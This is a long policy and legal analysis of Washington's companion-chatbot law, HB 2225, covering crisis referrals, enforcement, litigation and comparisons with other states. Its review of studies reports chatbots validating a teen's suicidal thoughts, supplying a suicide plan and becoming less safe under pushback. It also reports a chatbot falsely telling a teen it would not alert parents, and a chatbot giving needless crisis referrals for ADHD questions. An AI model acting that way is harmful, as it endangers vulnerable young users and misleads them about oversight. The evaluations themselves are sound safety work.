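| A | 90% | 1% | 11,335 | 150 |
| B | 90% | 0.1% | about 2,350 | 150 |
| C | 50% | 1.06% | about 11,330 | 750 |

Operators A and C would publish almost the same number of referrals, although C misses five times as many at-risk users as A. Operator B would publish about a fifth as many referrals as A and look less active, even though it finds just as many at-risk users and refers far fewer users who are not at risk.

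The law doesn't define a crisis referral notification either. The term could cover only a pop-up with a hotline number, or it could include any sentence in which the chatbot suggests seeing a doctor. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens with 201 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis resource. The replies named a hotline for 23% of the prompts (about 46) and pointed to some kind of help for 74% (about 149). Counting every reply that pointed to help would therefore give a total about three times as large as counting only those that named a hotline.

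Unnecessary referrals also raise the count. Psychiatrists judged that none of 30 prompts about ADHD needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT provided one for 27 of them. The testers worried that teenagers who see such messages too often will stop reading them before one matters.

The number of notifications may also exceed the number of people who received them, because one user may receive twenty. The law doesn't require operators to report how many users they have, how many of the referrals went to minors, or how many people at risk the system missed. BakerHostetler pointed out that the law is also unclear about whether operators must count referrals issued before it takes effect. If they don't have to, the first full year of figures will cover 2027 and appear in 2028.

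The count may still be useful for tracking one company over time. If referrals fell by half in a year when the number of users grew, journalists and lawyers would have good reason to ask what had changed. The published description of the protocol could reveal more, since an expert can tell from it whether the operator examines whole conversations or only single messages. But the law requires "details" without specifying how many, and an operator won't want to explain exactly how to evade its filters.

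### How chatbots answer teenagers in crisis

Researchers can't ethically expose suicidal children to an untested chatbot, so they simulate the children instead. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians wrote ten profiles of users who differed in age, symptoms, level of suicide risk and how openly they talked about it. An AI model played these users in 90 conversations with general-purpose chatbots. Other AI models then rated the chatbots' answers on the same form that clinicians used, so the researchers could compare the two sets of ratings. Researchers can use this method to test thousands of conversations, although a simulated teenager may not write like a real one.

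*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of chatbot safety for teenagers. It used 22 safety criteria to assess 32,555 simulated conversations between 18 chatbots and users aged 13 to 17, with and without an instruction telling the chatbot that the user was a teenager. Without that instruction, more than 80% of the chatbots became less safe when the user pushed back on an answer. Failures to keep to limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. Those failures weren't about suicide, but a teenager who doesn't want a hotline number is likely to push back too, so operators should test how their chatbots respond when a user rejects the first referral.

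*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) examines how chatbots respond after they notice a crisis. Clinicians set out what a good reply should contain in each scenario, and the researchers scored 25 models by how many of these points they met. The best model met 88.4% and the median model 71.4%, compared with 98.7% for replies written as a clinical reference. Models fell furthest short on safety disclaimers (median 8.3%) and calming the situation (median 46%). They scored lower in conversations of several turns (68.5%) than in single exchanges (74.2%).

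The result most relevant to HB 2225 is that in 35.3% of conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it still missed at least one step that clinicians wanted for connecting the person with help. Detection and referral are therefore separate problems. Because the law's duty to refer isn't limited to reasonable measures, an operator whose chatbot detected that a user was suicidal but offered no crisis resource would struggle to defend itself.

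*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) includes an example of a chatbot that referred a user to crisis lines and still responded badly. A simulated teenage girl sent Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 the same opening message, saying that everyone would be better off without her. Claude and GPT recognised the risk in their first replies. The researchers marked a problem in Gemini's eleventh reply and another in Grok's twentieth. Grok had given her crisis lines but also validated her suicidal thoughts. One conversation with each product isn't enough to rank them, but the results suggest that testing only the first reply would miss some of the worst answers.

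In a before-and-after test of ChatGPT for Teens, Common Sense Media sent the same mental health prompts to accounts registered to a 13-year-old. Across the 201 prompts that needed a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. Results varied greatly by subject.

| Subject | Replies naming a hotline before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
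| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

For suicide and self-harm, 88% of replies included a resource in both periods. HB 2225 would apply most clearly to the roughly one in eight that didn't. The drop for depression is the largest in the table, but section 5 doesn't cover a depressed teenager who hasn't expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. No replies about eating disorders named a hotline, though 83% included another resource after the launch.

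The share of replies that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%, and clinical reviewers considered much of the content sound. But only 13% of replies to these 201 prompts contained a question after the launch, compared with nearly all of them before. The earlier questions often checked whether the teenager was safe or had taken anything. Legislators wanted chatbots to do less to keep teenagers talking, and shorter replies with fewer questions may have that effect. In an emergency, though, a teenager's answer to a question can reveal that she has already taken pills.

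OpenAI told Reuters that the testing didn't accurately reflect how its safeguards work. The testers acknowledged that if OpenAI updated the underlying model between July and September, the update could explain some of the changes instead of the new teen settings.

Older tests found more dangerous answers. *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025) describes a 2025 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which researchers posed as three 13-year-olds. Each persona sent ChatGPT 20 prepared prompts on self-harm and suicide, eating disorders or substance abuse. For the child struggling with self-harm, 44% of the replies were harmful, and one contained a plan for suicide. Models have changed several times since, so that percentage is a poor guide to current products. The test still shows why the law needs a rule about what the chatbot writes as well as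 one about hotlines.

### Do referrals lead people to seek help?

These tests measure whether the chatbot offered a hotline. They cannot show whether the referral helps, because the teenagers are simulated and do not call. A referral helps a real child only if she reads the message, believes that it applies to her, contacts the service and reaches somebody who can help.

How the message is written probably matters. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's replies to the same mental health prompts became about half as long after the launch, but their reading level rose from eighth grade to almost tenth grade. Fewer replies used urgent phrases such as "right now" or "call 911". A 13-year-old in distress may not understand a referral that contains clinical vocabulary, even if a lawyer would consider it compliant.

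Operators could learn much more than outside researchers can about whether referrals work. They could compare two wordings of a referral by counting how many users tap the hotline link, without recording what anyone said to a counsellor. OpenAI already measures how teens respond to break reminders. It reported that in nearly half of the teen conversations where a reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. That figure has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many would have stopped anyway. A count of hotline taps would need a comparison group too. HB 2225 doesn't require operators to measure whether their referrals have any effect.

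The case for requiring referrals therefore rests mostly on common sense and on how easy they are to provide. Showing a phone number takes a moment, and a teenager can't call a free crisis line without knowing it exists. But legislators had no good evidence that chatbot referrals prevent suicides, and a company shouldn't assume a child is safe because its chatbot displayed a number.

### Should an operator alert parents or emergency services?

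The argument for alerting parents is that a referral relies on the child to seek help. A suicidal 14-year-old may be unable or unwilling to call a stranger, while a parent who knows about the danger can stay with her, lock away medicines and find a doctor.

OpenAI chose to alert parents without waiting for a law. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*, a small team of trained people reviews the case when its systems detect possible self-harm. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, the company contacts parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out. HLTH (2025) reported that OpenAI would rather alert a parent unnecessarily than miss an emergency, and that it was working on ways to reach the police or emergency services if a life was in danger and no parent responded. OpenAI has since added alerts about eating disorders.

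Human review reduces false alarms. Suppose reviewers examine all 11,335 flagged users in the earlier example, correctly confirm 95% of those at risk, and dismiss 95% of the false alarms. They would send about 1,280 correct alerts and 500 false ones, so 72% of alerts would be right instead of 12%. But strangers would read the private conversations of nearly 10,000 people who were not at risk. Review also takes time, and the reviewers would dismiss about 70 people who were at risk.

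OpenAI's alerts to parents have worked poorly in testing so far. Common Sense Media linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts, and testers openly discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but no parent account received an alert. Accounts used for weeks of testing produced only four alerts. One arrived three hours after the first serious disclosure, and another arrived three days after. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. That explains some of the failures, but some test accounts had been linked for longer.

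Alerts also reach only families with linked accounts, and teenagers can refuse to link or unlink later. In August, Common Sense Media noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew how many families had linked their accounts. Parents who link can't read the chats, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, and the alerts in Common Sense Media's test didn't say when the chat took place. A parent who receives an alert therefore has to start a difficult conversation with very little information.

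The main argument against mandatory alerts is that they can put a child in danger. Amara, the test persona whose father is abusive, wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Other teenagers may stop confiding in the chatbot, or move to one that sends no alerts and has weaker safeguards. Secret alerts would be worse for trust. ChatGPT told one simulated 16-year-old with a linked account that it wouldn't contact parents, although parental notifications were turned on.

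The same objections apply more strongly to calling emergency services. An operator may know only a user's email address and approximate location, and an unexpected visit from armed police can frighten or endanger a person in crisis. Virginia's SB 796, which didn't become law, would have required operators to make a reasonable attempt to alert the police or emergency services in some high-risk cases. The Future of Privacy Forum said the bill had raised significant concerns about privacy and users' safety.

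These objections are strongest against automatically alerting a parent after a single flagged message. They are weaker if a trained person first reviews the conversation, looks for signs of abuse at home and can contact someone other than the parent. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. A version for teenagers could let Amara choose an aunt or a school counsellor before a crisis. HB 2225 would allow an operator to build such a feature, and to alert parents or emergency services as part of its protocol, but leaves those decisions to the operator.

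## Who can enforce the law, and what could a harmed family recover?

Washington's attorney general can enforce HB 2225, and anyone who loses money or property because an operator breaks the law can sue. These private suits fall under the Consumer Protection Act and cover only economic losses. A family seeking compensation for a child's distress, injury or death would have to sue under other laws, such as product liability.

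### How section 6 works

Section 6 of HB 2225 makes every violation "an unfair or deceptive act in trade or commerce" under Washington's Consumer Protection Act. HB 2225 sets no fines or damages of its own, but the Consumer Protection Act's existing remedies apply to a missing hourly notice much as they do to a false advertisement.

An injured person's right to sue over a violation of HB 2225, without waiting for a government agency, comes from Washington's Consumer Protection Act, in *RCW 19.86.090* (Revised Code of Washington). That section limits who can sue. Someone who read only HB 2225 would miss this limit, because no section of the bill mentions private lawsuits. Law firms often describe HB 2225 itself as creating this private right of action, including Hunton, which gave no section number, and Morgan Lewis in *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

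The attorney general and private plaintiffs can ask a court for different things. The maximum penalties below come from Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.86.140*.

| | Attorney general | Private plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| Order to stop the violation | Yes | Yes |
| Compensation | Can ask the court to restore people's money or property | Actual damages, which the court may treble within a $25,000 cap |
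| Civil penalties | Up to $7,500 per violation, plus $5,000 in some cases; up to $125,000 for breaking an injunction | None |
| Legal costs | Yes | Yes, including a reasonable attorney's fee |
| Proof of injury | Not required | Required, and only injury to "business or property" counts |

### What the attorney general can do

The attorney general has the stronger position because the state doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed. If an operator never built a crisis protocol, the attorney general can sue before a child is hurt.

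If an operator failed to show one required notice to each of 1,000 minors and a court counted each failure as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $7.5 million, at $7,500 per violation. HB 2225 doesn't specify whether those failures would count as 1,000 violations or one, and a judge can set a penalty below the maximum.

The extra $5,000 applies to unlawful acts that "target or impact specific individuals or communities" based on characteristics that include age. If it applied to all 1,000 violations, the maximum would rise to $12.5 million. An operator could argue that it targeted nobody because it ran the same product for everyone. The attorney general could answer that "impact" doesn't require a company to aim at teenagers, and that section 4 protects minors because of their age. The attorney general's argument seems reasonably strong for a chatbot that courts 14-year-olds,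 but weaker for a notice failure that affected users of every age.

Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 19.86 RCW* also lets the attorney general demand documents, written answers and testimony. This power could matter more than the size of the penalties, because a family can save its child's chats, but only the operator has the records showing how it trained the chatbot, what its tests found and what it knew about the user's age.

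If the attorney general wins a final judgment ordering a company to stop breaking the law, families can generally use that judgment as initial proof in a later private suit, and the company must then rebut it. A company can instead sign an "assurance of discontinuance", a court-approved promise to stop that doesn't count as an admission. A quick settlement like this would protect current users sooner but give families less to use in court.

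Civil penalties go to the state, and the attorney general decides which cases to bring. If the attorney general does not take up a family's complaint, the family has to sue on its own.

HB 2225 doesn't direct the attorney general to publish guidance. In April 2026, Morgan Lewis advised companies to watch for guidance and enforcement actions, which it expected to clarify the law over time. Guidance from the attorney general would show how the state intended to enforce the law, but a court could still read phrases such as "directed to minors" differently.

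### What a private plaintiff must prove

The Consumer Protection Act originally allowed only the attorney general to sue. About a decade after the act passed in 1961, legislators also allowed private lawsuits to encourage citizens to help enforce it. In *Hangman Ridge Training Stables, Inc. v. Safeco Title Ins. Co.* (1986), the Washington Supreme Court set out five elements that a private plaintiff must prove.

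| Element | Does HB 2225 settle it? |
|---|---|
| An unfair or deceptive act or practice | Yes, once the plaintiff proves a violation |
| In trade or commerce | Yes, once the plaintiff proves a violation |
| An effect on the public interest | Yes, by the legislature's declaration in section 6 |
| Injury to the plaintiff's business or property | No |
| A causal link between the act and the injury | No |

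Suppose a chatbot tells a boy to hide his self-harm from his mother. If she sues, she must prove that the operator violated the law, which may mean showing that it knew he was a minor and hadn't taken reasonable measures. She must also show that the violation caused someone to lose money or property. She doesn't have to persuade a judge that the conduct was unfair or that it affects the public interest.

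Hangman Ridge shows why that last step matters. A couple sued a title insurance company over a tax bill of about $3,500 that they blamed on its handling of a property transfer. The trial judge found that they had not been injured but still awarded them about $45,000 in legal fees and costs. The Washington Supreme Court reversed the award because the couple had failed to prove four of the five elements, including injury.

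A family that wants only a court order to stop the violations must meet the same condition, because RCW 19.86.090 allows an injunction only to a person "injured in his or her business or property". So a teenager who used a free chatbot and suffered only emotional harm can't get an injunction under the act, even with a complete record of the violations.

### Why a child's distress or death doesn't count

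Washington courts don't count harm to a person's body or mind as injury to "business or property" under the Consumer Protection Act. Nine days after the governor signed HB 2225, the Washington Supreme Court repeated in *Montes v. SPARC Group LLC* (2026) that the act excludes personal injury, mental distress, embarrassment and inconvenience. Chief Justice Stephens dissented because she thought the majority defined injury too narrowly, but she agreed that the act excludes all four, so a child's distress would not be covered even under her view.

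The act also doesn't cover bills that result from a personal injury. In *Ambach v. French* (2009), Teresa Ambach developed a serious infection after shoulder surgery and sued the surgeon under the act for the extra cost of surgery over more conservative treatment. She had lost money, but the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the loss couldn't be separated from her physical injury. The trial judge had worried that allowing such claims could turn almost any malpractice case into a consumer case.

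If a chatbot encouraged a girl's eating disorder and her parents paid $20,000 for treatment, the operator would cite Ambach to argue that the expense resulted from personal injury, and a court would very probably agree. The same reasoning would prevent a family from recovering the cost of a funeral or of therapy after an exploitative relationship with a chatbot.

Two later cases limit Ambach, but only one is likely to help a harmed family. In Peoples v. United Services Automobile Association (2019), the state supreme court allowed a claim over medical benefits that an insurer had wrongly withheld, as Lewis Brisbois' *Washington Supreme Court Expands Scope of Consumer Protection Act* explains. The customer had paid for those benefits, whereas chatbot subscriptions don't promise to cover medical bills, so a family would struggle to use this exception.

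In Williams v. Lifestyle Lift (2013), a company had advertised cosmetic surgery as minimally invasive but performed a traditional facelift. A Washington appeals court held that a jury could treat the price the patient paid as a consumer injury, even though she said the operation had also injured her physically. By the same logic, parents might recover what they paid for a chatbot, but not what they paid a therapist afterwards.

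Legislators were concerned about emotional dependency, sexual material and suicide, so it is odd that the private remedy they chose for HB 2225 compensates people for financial losses. They could have written a broader one. Washington's law on immigration services, for example, lets "a person injured by a violation" recover actual damages or $1,000, whichever is greater, in addition to the Consumer Protection Act's remedies, according to FindLaw's *Washington Revised Code § 19.154.090*.

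### What a $120 subscription is worth in court

Suppose a father pays $10 a month for a year for his 15-year-old daughter to use a companion app, and the app violates section 4 by acting as her boyfriend. His loss is at most $120. A judge could increase the award to $360 and order the operator to pay his legal fees. In Oregon, a successful plaintiff can claim at least $1,000 per violation.

The father is the natural plaintiff because the money was his. He wouldn't have to be the app's user. The state supreme court held in Panag v. Farmers Insurance Company of Washington (2009) that the Consumer Protection Act doesn't require a consumer relationship between plaintiff and defendant.

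After *Montes*, though, even the $120 is uncertain, because being manipulated into a purchase isn't necessarily an economic loss. Shawnna Montes bought leggings for $6 because a shop advertised them as reduced from $12.50, but it had charged that price on only one day in the previous six months. The court accepted that she had described a deceptive scheme but held that she had lost nothing, because she got the leggings she wanted and didn't claim that they were worth less than $6.

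An operator will say that the father also got what he paid for, a year of access to a chatbot. His best answer is that the product was "objectively different from or less valuable than what was advertised", which the court gave as an example of a real loss. If the company had promoted the app as safe for teenagers, he could argue that an app that seduces them is a different product and worth much less. He could also point out that the court limited part of its reasoning to fungible, or interchangeable, goods like leggings. If the company made no promises about safety, his case would be much harder.

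This problem also affects the only rule in section 4 about money. A chatbot that says "If you don't upgrade, I'll forget everything about us" probably breaks the rule on soliciting purchases. But if the boy pays $20 and gets the upgrade, the operator can argue that he received what he bought. His claim would be stronger if the threat was false and the chatbot would have remembered him anyway, because the upgrade would not have given him the benefit he paid for.

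The $25,000 cap would matter only for much larger sums. If a teenager spent $12,000 on gifts for a character, triple damages would be $36,000. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the cap applies to the whole award, which would reduce it to $25,000, or only to the $24,000 increase, which would leave the award at $36,000.

Awards of legal fees make small claims practical. Beresford Law's *Damages And Attorney's Fees Under The Washington Consumer Protection Act* describes a 2006 case in which a consumer proved damages of $4.27 and was awarded more than $90,000 in fees. A lawyer might therefore take the father's case or combine it with others. If 10,000 subscribers each had a valid $120 claim, their actual damages would total $1.2 million.

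None of this helps families whose children used a free version and bought nothing. They may have no claim under the act, however badly the chatbot behaved. An operator could therefore face more private lawsuits over paying users than over free users it treated the same way.

### Product liability and wrongful death

Families can seek compensation for the harm itself under Washington's product liability act. The act is the only route for claims over injuries caused by products, so a family can't avoid its requirements by calling the claim ordinary negligence.

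Until 2026, families suing a company over a suicide faced a serious obstacle. Defendants could argue that the suicide was a "superseding cause", an independent act that breaks the causal link between a company's conduct and a death. A state appeals court accepted that argument in a suit against Amazon by the families of four people who had died by suicide. The court relied on a 1930 rule that generally barred liability unless the defendant had caused the person to lose control of their actions.

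The state supreme court reversed that decision in *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026) on February 19, two days after the House passed HB 2225. It held that suicide doesn't automatically defeat a negligence claim under the product liability act. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fails to Stop Reinstated Teen Suicide Substance Claims* (2026) reported that the court also agreed that Amazon owed its customers a duty of reasonable care. The families had alleged that the company knew of the risk and continued its sales practices.

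The decision probably helps bereaved parents more than anything in section 6 does, but it only let the case continue. The court had to assume the families' allegations were true. The families still have to prove that Amazon was careless and that its carelessness was a cause of the deaths.

A family bringing a product liability claim against a chatbot company would first have to show that the chatbot is a "product." The company could argue that it is a service, or that a conversation isn't something anyone can sell. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over Sewell Setzer's death to proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the Character.AI app. That ruling doesn't bind Washington's courts. If they rejected the product liability claim, the family could still try an ordinary negligence claim.

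HB 2225 could help in either kind of case. In Washington, a jury may generally treat the breach of a duty set by statute as evidence of negligence, though not as conclusive proof. If a company had no working crisis protocol, a family could cite section 5 to show what a careful operator would have done. The law may therefore be more useful as evidence in an injury case than as the basis of a consumer claim.

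Causation would still be hard to prove. A teenager who confides in a chatbot may already be depressed, bullied or in conflict with their family, and the company's lawyers will argue that those problems caused the harm. Chat logs can show what the chatbot wrote and how the teenager replied, but they can rarely show what would have happened without the chatbot.

A family could recover far more than $360. Parents who prove a wrongful death claim for a minor child can seek medical expenses and damages for the loss of the child's love and companionship. But Washington generally doesn't allow punitive damages, which are extra sums meant to punish a defendant.

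### Where the main lawsuits stand

HB 2225 takes effect in January, so no chatbot case can test it before then. Families harmed before that date can still sue under the Consumer Protection Act, but section 6 won't apply, so they have to prove that the company's conduct was unfair or deceptive and affected the public interest.

The Setzer and Peralta families settled with Character.AI, which spared them years of litigation but left no ruling on fault. The Raine family's case against OpenAI was still open in September. If it reaches a jury, it may better show how jurors view a general-purpose assistant.

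Even after the settlements, Character.AI still faces private lawsuits alleging that its chatbots pushed children towards suicide and self-harm, as well as investigations by US states and foreign regulators, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Kentucky has also filed a complaint.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

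Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business under court supervision.

Two days later, Washington's attorney general, Nick Brown, joined other states in a filing that asked for protections for children and consumers in any sale. His office's *AG Brown seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* cited harm to children and the handling of sensitive information. In the filing, the states told the court and potential buyers that they had unresolved concerns and might object later. It was not a lawsuit or a formal objection, as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explained.

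Character.ai's first draft of a sale contract included none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. In November, 42 attorneys general opposed the planned sale of users' private chats. Washington's attorney general was among them, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

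Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Some chats were sexual, and others concerned self-harm or eating disorders. The data also included risk scores the company assigned to flagged users. The states said that nothing in the deal would require the buyer to follow the existing privacy policy or honour requests to delete data.

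HB 2225 wouldn't have prevented this, because it has no rule about selling conversations. Deleting all the chats could also hurt some families, since they may be their best evidence. A court could deal with both concerns by restricting the buyer's use of the data while preserving records for people with claims.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed in November and backed by the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney bid $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of the company's intellectual property (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The sales still needed court approval, and a hearing was scheduled for December 7 and 8 (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026).

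Bankruptcy usually means delay and less money for families with unresolved claims. It generally pauses private lawsuits against the company, and people who say the company harmed them must seek a share of what remains, usually after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid. The two winning bids total about $52 million, not all of it cash. A buyer in such a sale often takes the business free of most of the seller's debts. State regulators can usually continue cases that protect the public, but they can't simply collect penalties while the bankruptcy is under way.

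HB 2225 still applies to a chatbot after a bankruptcy sale. From January 1, whoever offers Character.AI to users in Washington will have an operator's duties under the law. If the purchased records identify some users as minors, the new owner will find it hard to deny knowing their ages. But the state and any injured customers can collect only what the operator can pay, and a company created to buy one app may have few other assets.

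## Why did commentators call Washington's protections the strongest?

The claim comes mainly from one law firm. On April 7, 2026, two weeks after the governor signed HB 2225, BakerHostetler wrote that the law created "the strongest protections for both the general population and minors". The firm compared it with only three other laws, from California, New York and Oregon. The four laws' texts support the claim in one important respect, because Washington restricted the widest range of chatbot behaviour towards minors. But Oregon's law probably reached more minors, and both Oregon and California gave injured families a better remedy.

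### What each commentator claimed

BakerHostetler ranked Washington's protections for minors first, mainly because they apply both when the operator knows a user is a minor and when the chatbot is aimed at minors. The firm also considered California's reminders too infrequent and its limits on sexual content too narrow. It described Oregon's bill as awaiting the governor's signature, although Gluck dates its enactment to March 31. That mistake didn't affect the comparison, because Oregon's legislature had settled the text on March 5.

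The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, called Washington's law "the most prescriptive" of the three on the West Coast, which is different from calling it the strongest. A prescriptive law gives detailed instructions, but it could specify the wording, size and colour of every notice and still have no penalty for ignoring it. In a chart accompanying the think tank's analysis, Gluck also called Oregon's rules for minors the broadest in scope and its suicide and self-harm protocol the most prescriptive.

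Fisher Phillips wrote on March 27 that HB 2225 was "the first legislation with prohibitions of this nature", referring to its rules on manipulation. This is true by date of signature, since Washington's governor signed a week before Oregon's. But Oregon's legislature had approved limits on some of the same behaviour six days before Washington's final vote.

Other lawyers and analysts described the law in different terms. *Washington State Enacts First-of-Its-Kind Chatbot Disclosure Law* (Buckley, 2026) didn't explain what made the law the first of its kind. It can't have been the recurring notices, because *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (New York State Senate, 2025) had required them since November 2025. *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* (MultiState, 2026) said more cautiously that Washington took "a broader approach" than Oregon, and cited the hourly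 reminders and the mention of eating disorders.

Some commentators preferred Oregon's law. Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546* called it the first with "real enforcement teeth" because injured users could claim $1,000 per violation, although California's law already offered the same sum. The week Ferguson signed HB 2225, Zweifel-Keegan wrote that Oregon's bill "goes even farther" because of those damages. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compared the three West Coast laws without ranking them.

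These commentators all compared legal texts. None had evidence about which law made children safer, and the Washington and Oregon laws had not yet taken effect.

### The four laws side by side

New York acted first, with *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), which became article 47 of the state's General Business Law. California followed in October 2025 with *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243. The Oregon Legislative Assembly passed *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), or SB 1546, in a final vote on March 5, 2026, and the Washington State Legislature passed HB 2225 six days later. This table follows the wording of the four laws.

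| | Washington | Oregon | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2026 | November 5, 2025 |
| When the rules for minors apply | The operator knows the user is a minor, or the chatbot is directed to minors | The operator knows or has reason to believe the user is a minor | The operator knows the user is a minor | No separate rules for minors |
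| Notices to all users | At the start and every three hours | Only if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human | Only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking so | At the start, but no more than once a day, and every three hours |
| Notices to minors | At the start and every hour | A disclosure, then a reminder every three hours with a prompt to take a break | The same as Oregon | The same as for adults |
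| Sexual content with minors | Explicit content and "suggestive dialogue" | Sexual innuendo, explicit images, and suggesting that the minor engage in explicit conduct | Explicit images, and directly stating that the minor should engage in explicit conduct | No rule |
| Emotional manipulation of minors | An open list of eight techniques | Simulated dependence and romantic interest, rewards that prolong use, and emotional pressure when a minor wants to leave | No rule | No rule |
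| Crisis protocol | Reasonable detection methods, including for eating disorders; referral to crisis resources | Evidence-based detection; referral to the 988 line or a youth line; clinical best practices if the user remains at risk | Referral to crisis services; evidence-based measurement of suicidal thoughts | Reasonable efforts to detect and address risk; referral to crisis services |
| Public reporting | The operator publishes its protocol and yearly number of referrals | The same, in a yearly report | The operator publishes its protocol and reports referrals to a state office, which publishes the data | None |
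| Remedies | Attorney general; private suits for loss of money or property | Private suits for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The same as Oregon | Attorney general; penalties of up to $15,000 a day |

### Where Washington went furthest

Washington's law most clearly exceeds the others on manipulation, which the laws of California and New York don't address. Oregon restricts some of the same behaviour, such as acting abandoned when a minor says goodbye. But it has no specific rule against encouraging secrecy from parents, isolating a child from friends, discouraging breaks or asking for money to keep the relationship going. If a chatbot told a 14-year-old to hide its messages from her mother, that would match an example in Washington's statute, while in Oregon her family would have to rely on a rule written for something else. Washington's list of examples is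 also not exhaustive, so a court can apply it to new techniques.

Washington's rule on sexual content is much broader than California's. California's SB 243 requires reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from showing minors explicit images or directly telling them to engage in explicit conduct. A chatbot could therefore describe a sex scene in words to a 13-year-old without breaking that rule, provided it didn't tell her to take part in one. Washington's rule covers such descriptions, as well as flirting.

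Washington's protections on this subject are stronger than Oregon's, but by much less than the Future of Privacy Forum suggested. The Forum compared Washington's provision on "suggestive dialogue" with Oregon's rule against suggesting that a minor engage in explicit conduct. But Oregon's law also covers "sexual innuendo" and simulated romantic interest, which include much of what most people would call suggestive.

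Oregon's wording gives operators an extra argument because it lists innuendo among statements that would lead a reasonable person to believe they were talking to "another natural person". An operator could say that a flirtatious line from a cartoon dragon wouldn't make anyone believe that. A family could reply that the legislature had already put innuendo in that category. Washington's rule on suggestive dialogue doesn't raise this question.

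Washington's law probably also covers the most products. Oregon and New York count a system as a companion only if it shows three specific behaviours. One is asking unprompted questions about emotions, so a chatbot could avoid the definition by using leading statements instead. Jon Pincus found the same loophole in Washington's first draft. New York also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general assistant could try to use that exemption even if thousands of teenagers confide in its product.

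California's definition is closer to Washington's but adds that the system must be capable of meeting a user's "social needs". The text joins this phrase to the other elements with "and", so it is an extra condition and more likely to narrow the law, though Gluck thought it might widen it. California's exemption for customer service bots is also wider, because a bot used only for customer service keeps the exemption even if it forms a relationship with customers.

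Washington requires hourly notices for known minors, so a long evening chat that would bring four notices there would normally bring two in the other states. This is probably one of Washington's less valuable advantages, because such labels had little effect in experiments with adults.

Adults gain more from Washington's rules on disclosing that a chatbot is not human. In California and Oregon, an operator can skip the general notice if no reasonable person would mistake its chatbot for a human. Washington always requires the notice, and it also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human to users of any age. Oregon has a similar safeguard against such claims for minors, though Gluck credited only Washington with one.

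Washington's chatbot law is also the only one of the four states' laws that mentions eating disorders, and the only one that allows both private suits and action by the attorney general. *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*, from Miller Nash, pointed out that Oregon's law relies entirely on private suits. A private plaintiff must first suffer a loss or injury, a requirement that doesn't apply to Washington's attorney general.

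### Where Oregon and California went further

Oregon's "reason to believe" standard probably protects more teenagers than Washington's two tests. If the 15-year-old who gave an adult birth date and then asked for help with ninth-grade biology lived in Washington, her family would have to argue that the operator "knows" her age. In Oregon, they would only have to show that it had reason to believe she was a minor, and a few more messages about her classes and curfew might be enough. Gluck expected this standard to require companies to act on such signals.

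BakerHostetler emphasised that only Washington covered chatbots directed to minors. This second test helps a teenager on an app aimed at high school students, because the operator must protect every user, even without evidence that a particular user is a minor. But an operator that markets an app to high school students would struggle to deny that it had reason to believe its users were minors, so Oregon's standard would probably cover most of them too. Washington's second test doesn't help a teenager on a general assistant that isn't aimed at minors, where protection depends on the knowledge standard alone.

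Oregon's shorter list of manipulative behaviour also includes some things that Washington's doesn't, such as rewards or affirmations, "on a variable schedule or otherwise", that are meant to keep a minor engaged. On a variable schedule, the user can't predict when the next reward will come, as with a slot machine. If an app unlocked a new level of intimacy after a random number of messages, Oregon's rule would describe that feature closely, while a family in Washington would have to argue that the law covers it without listing it.

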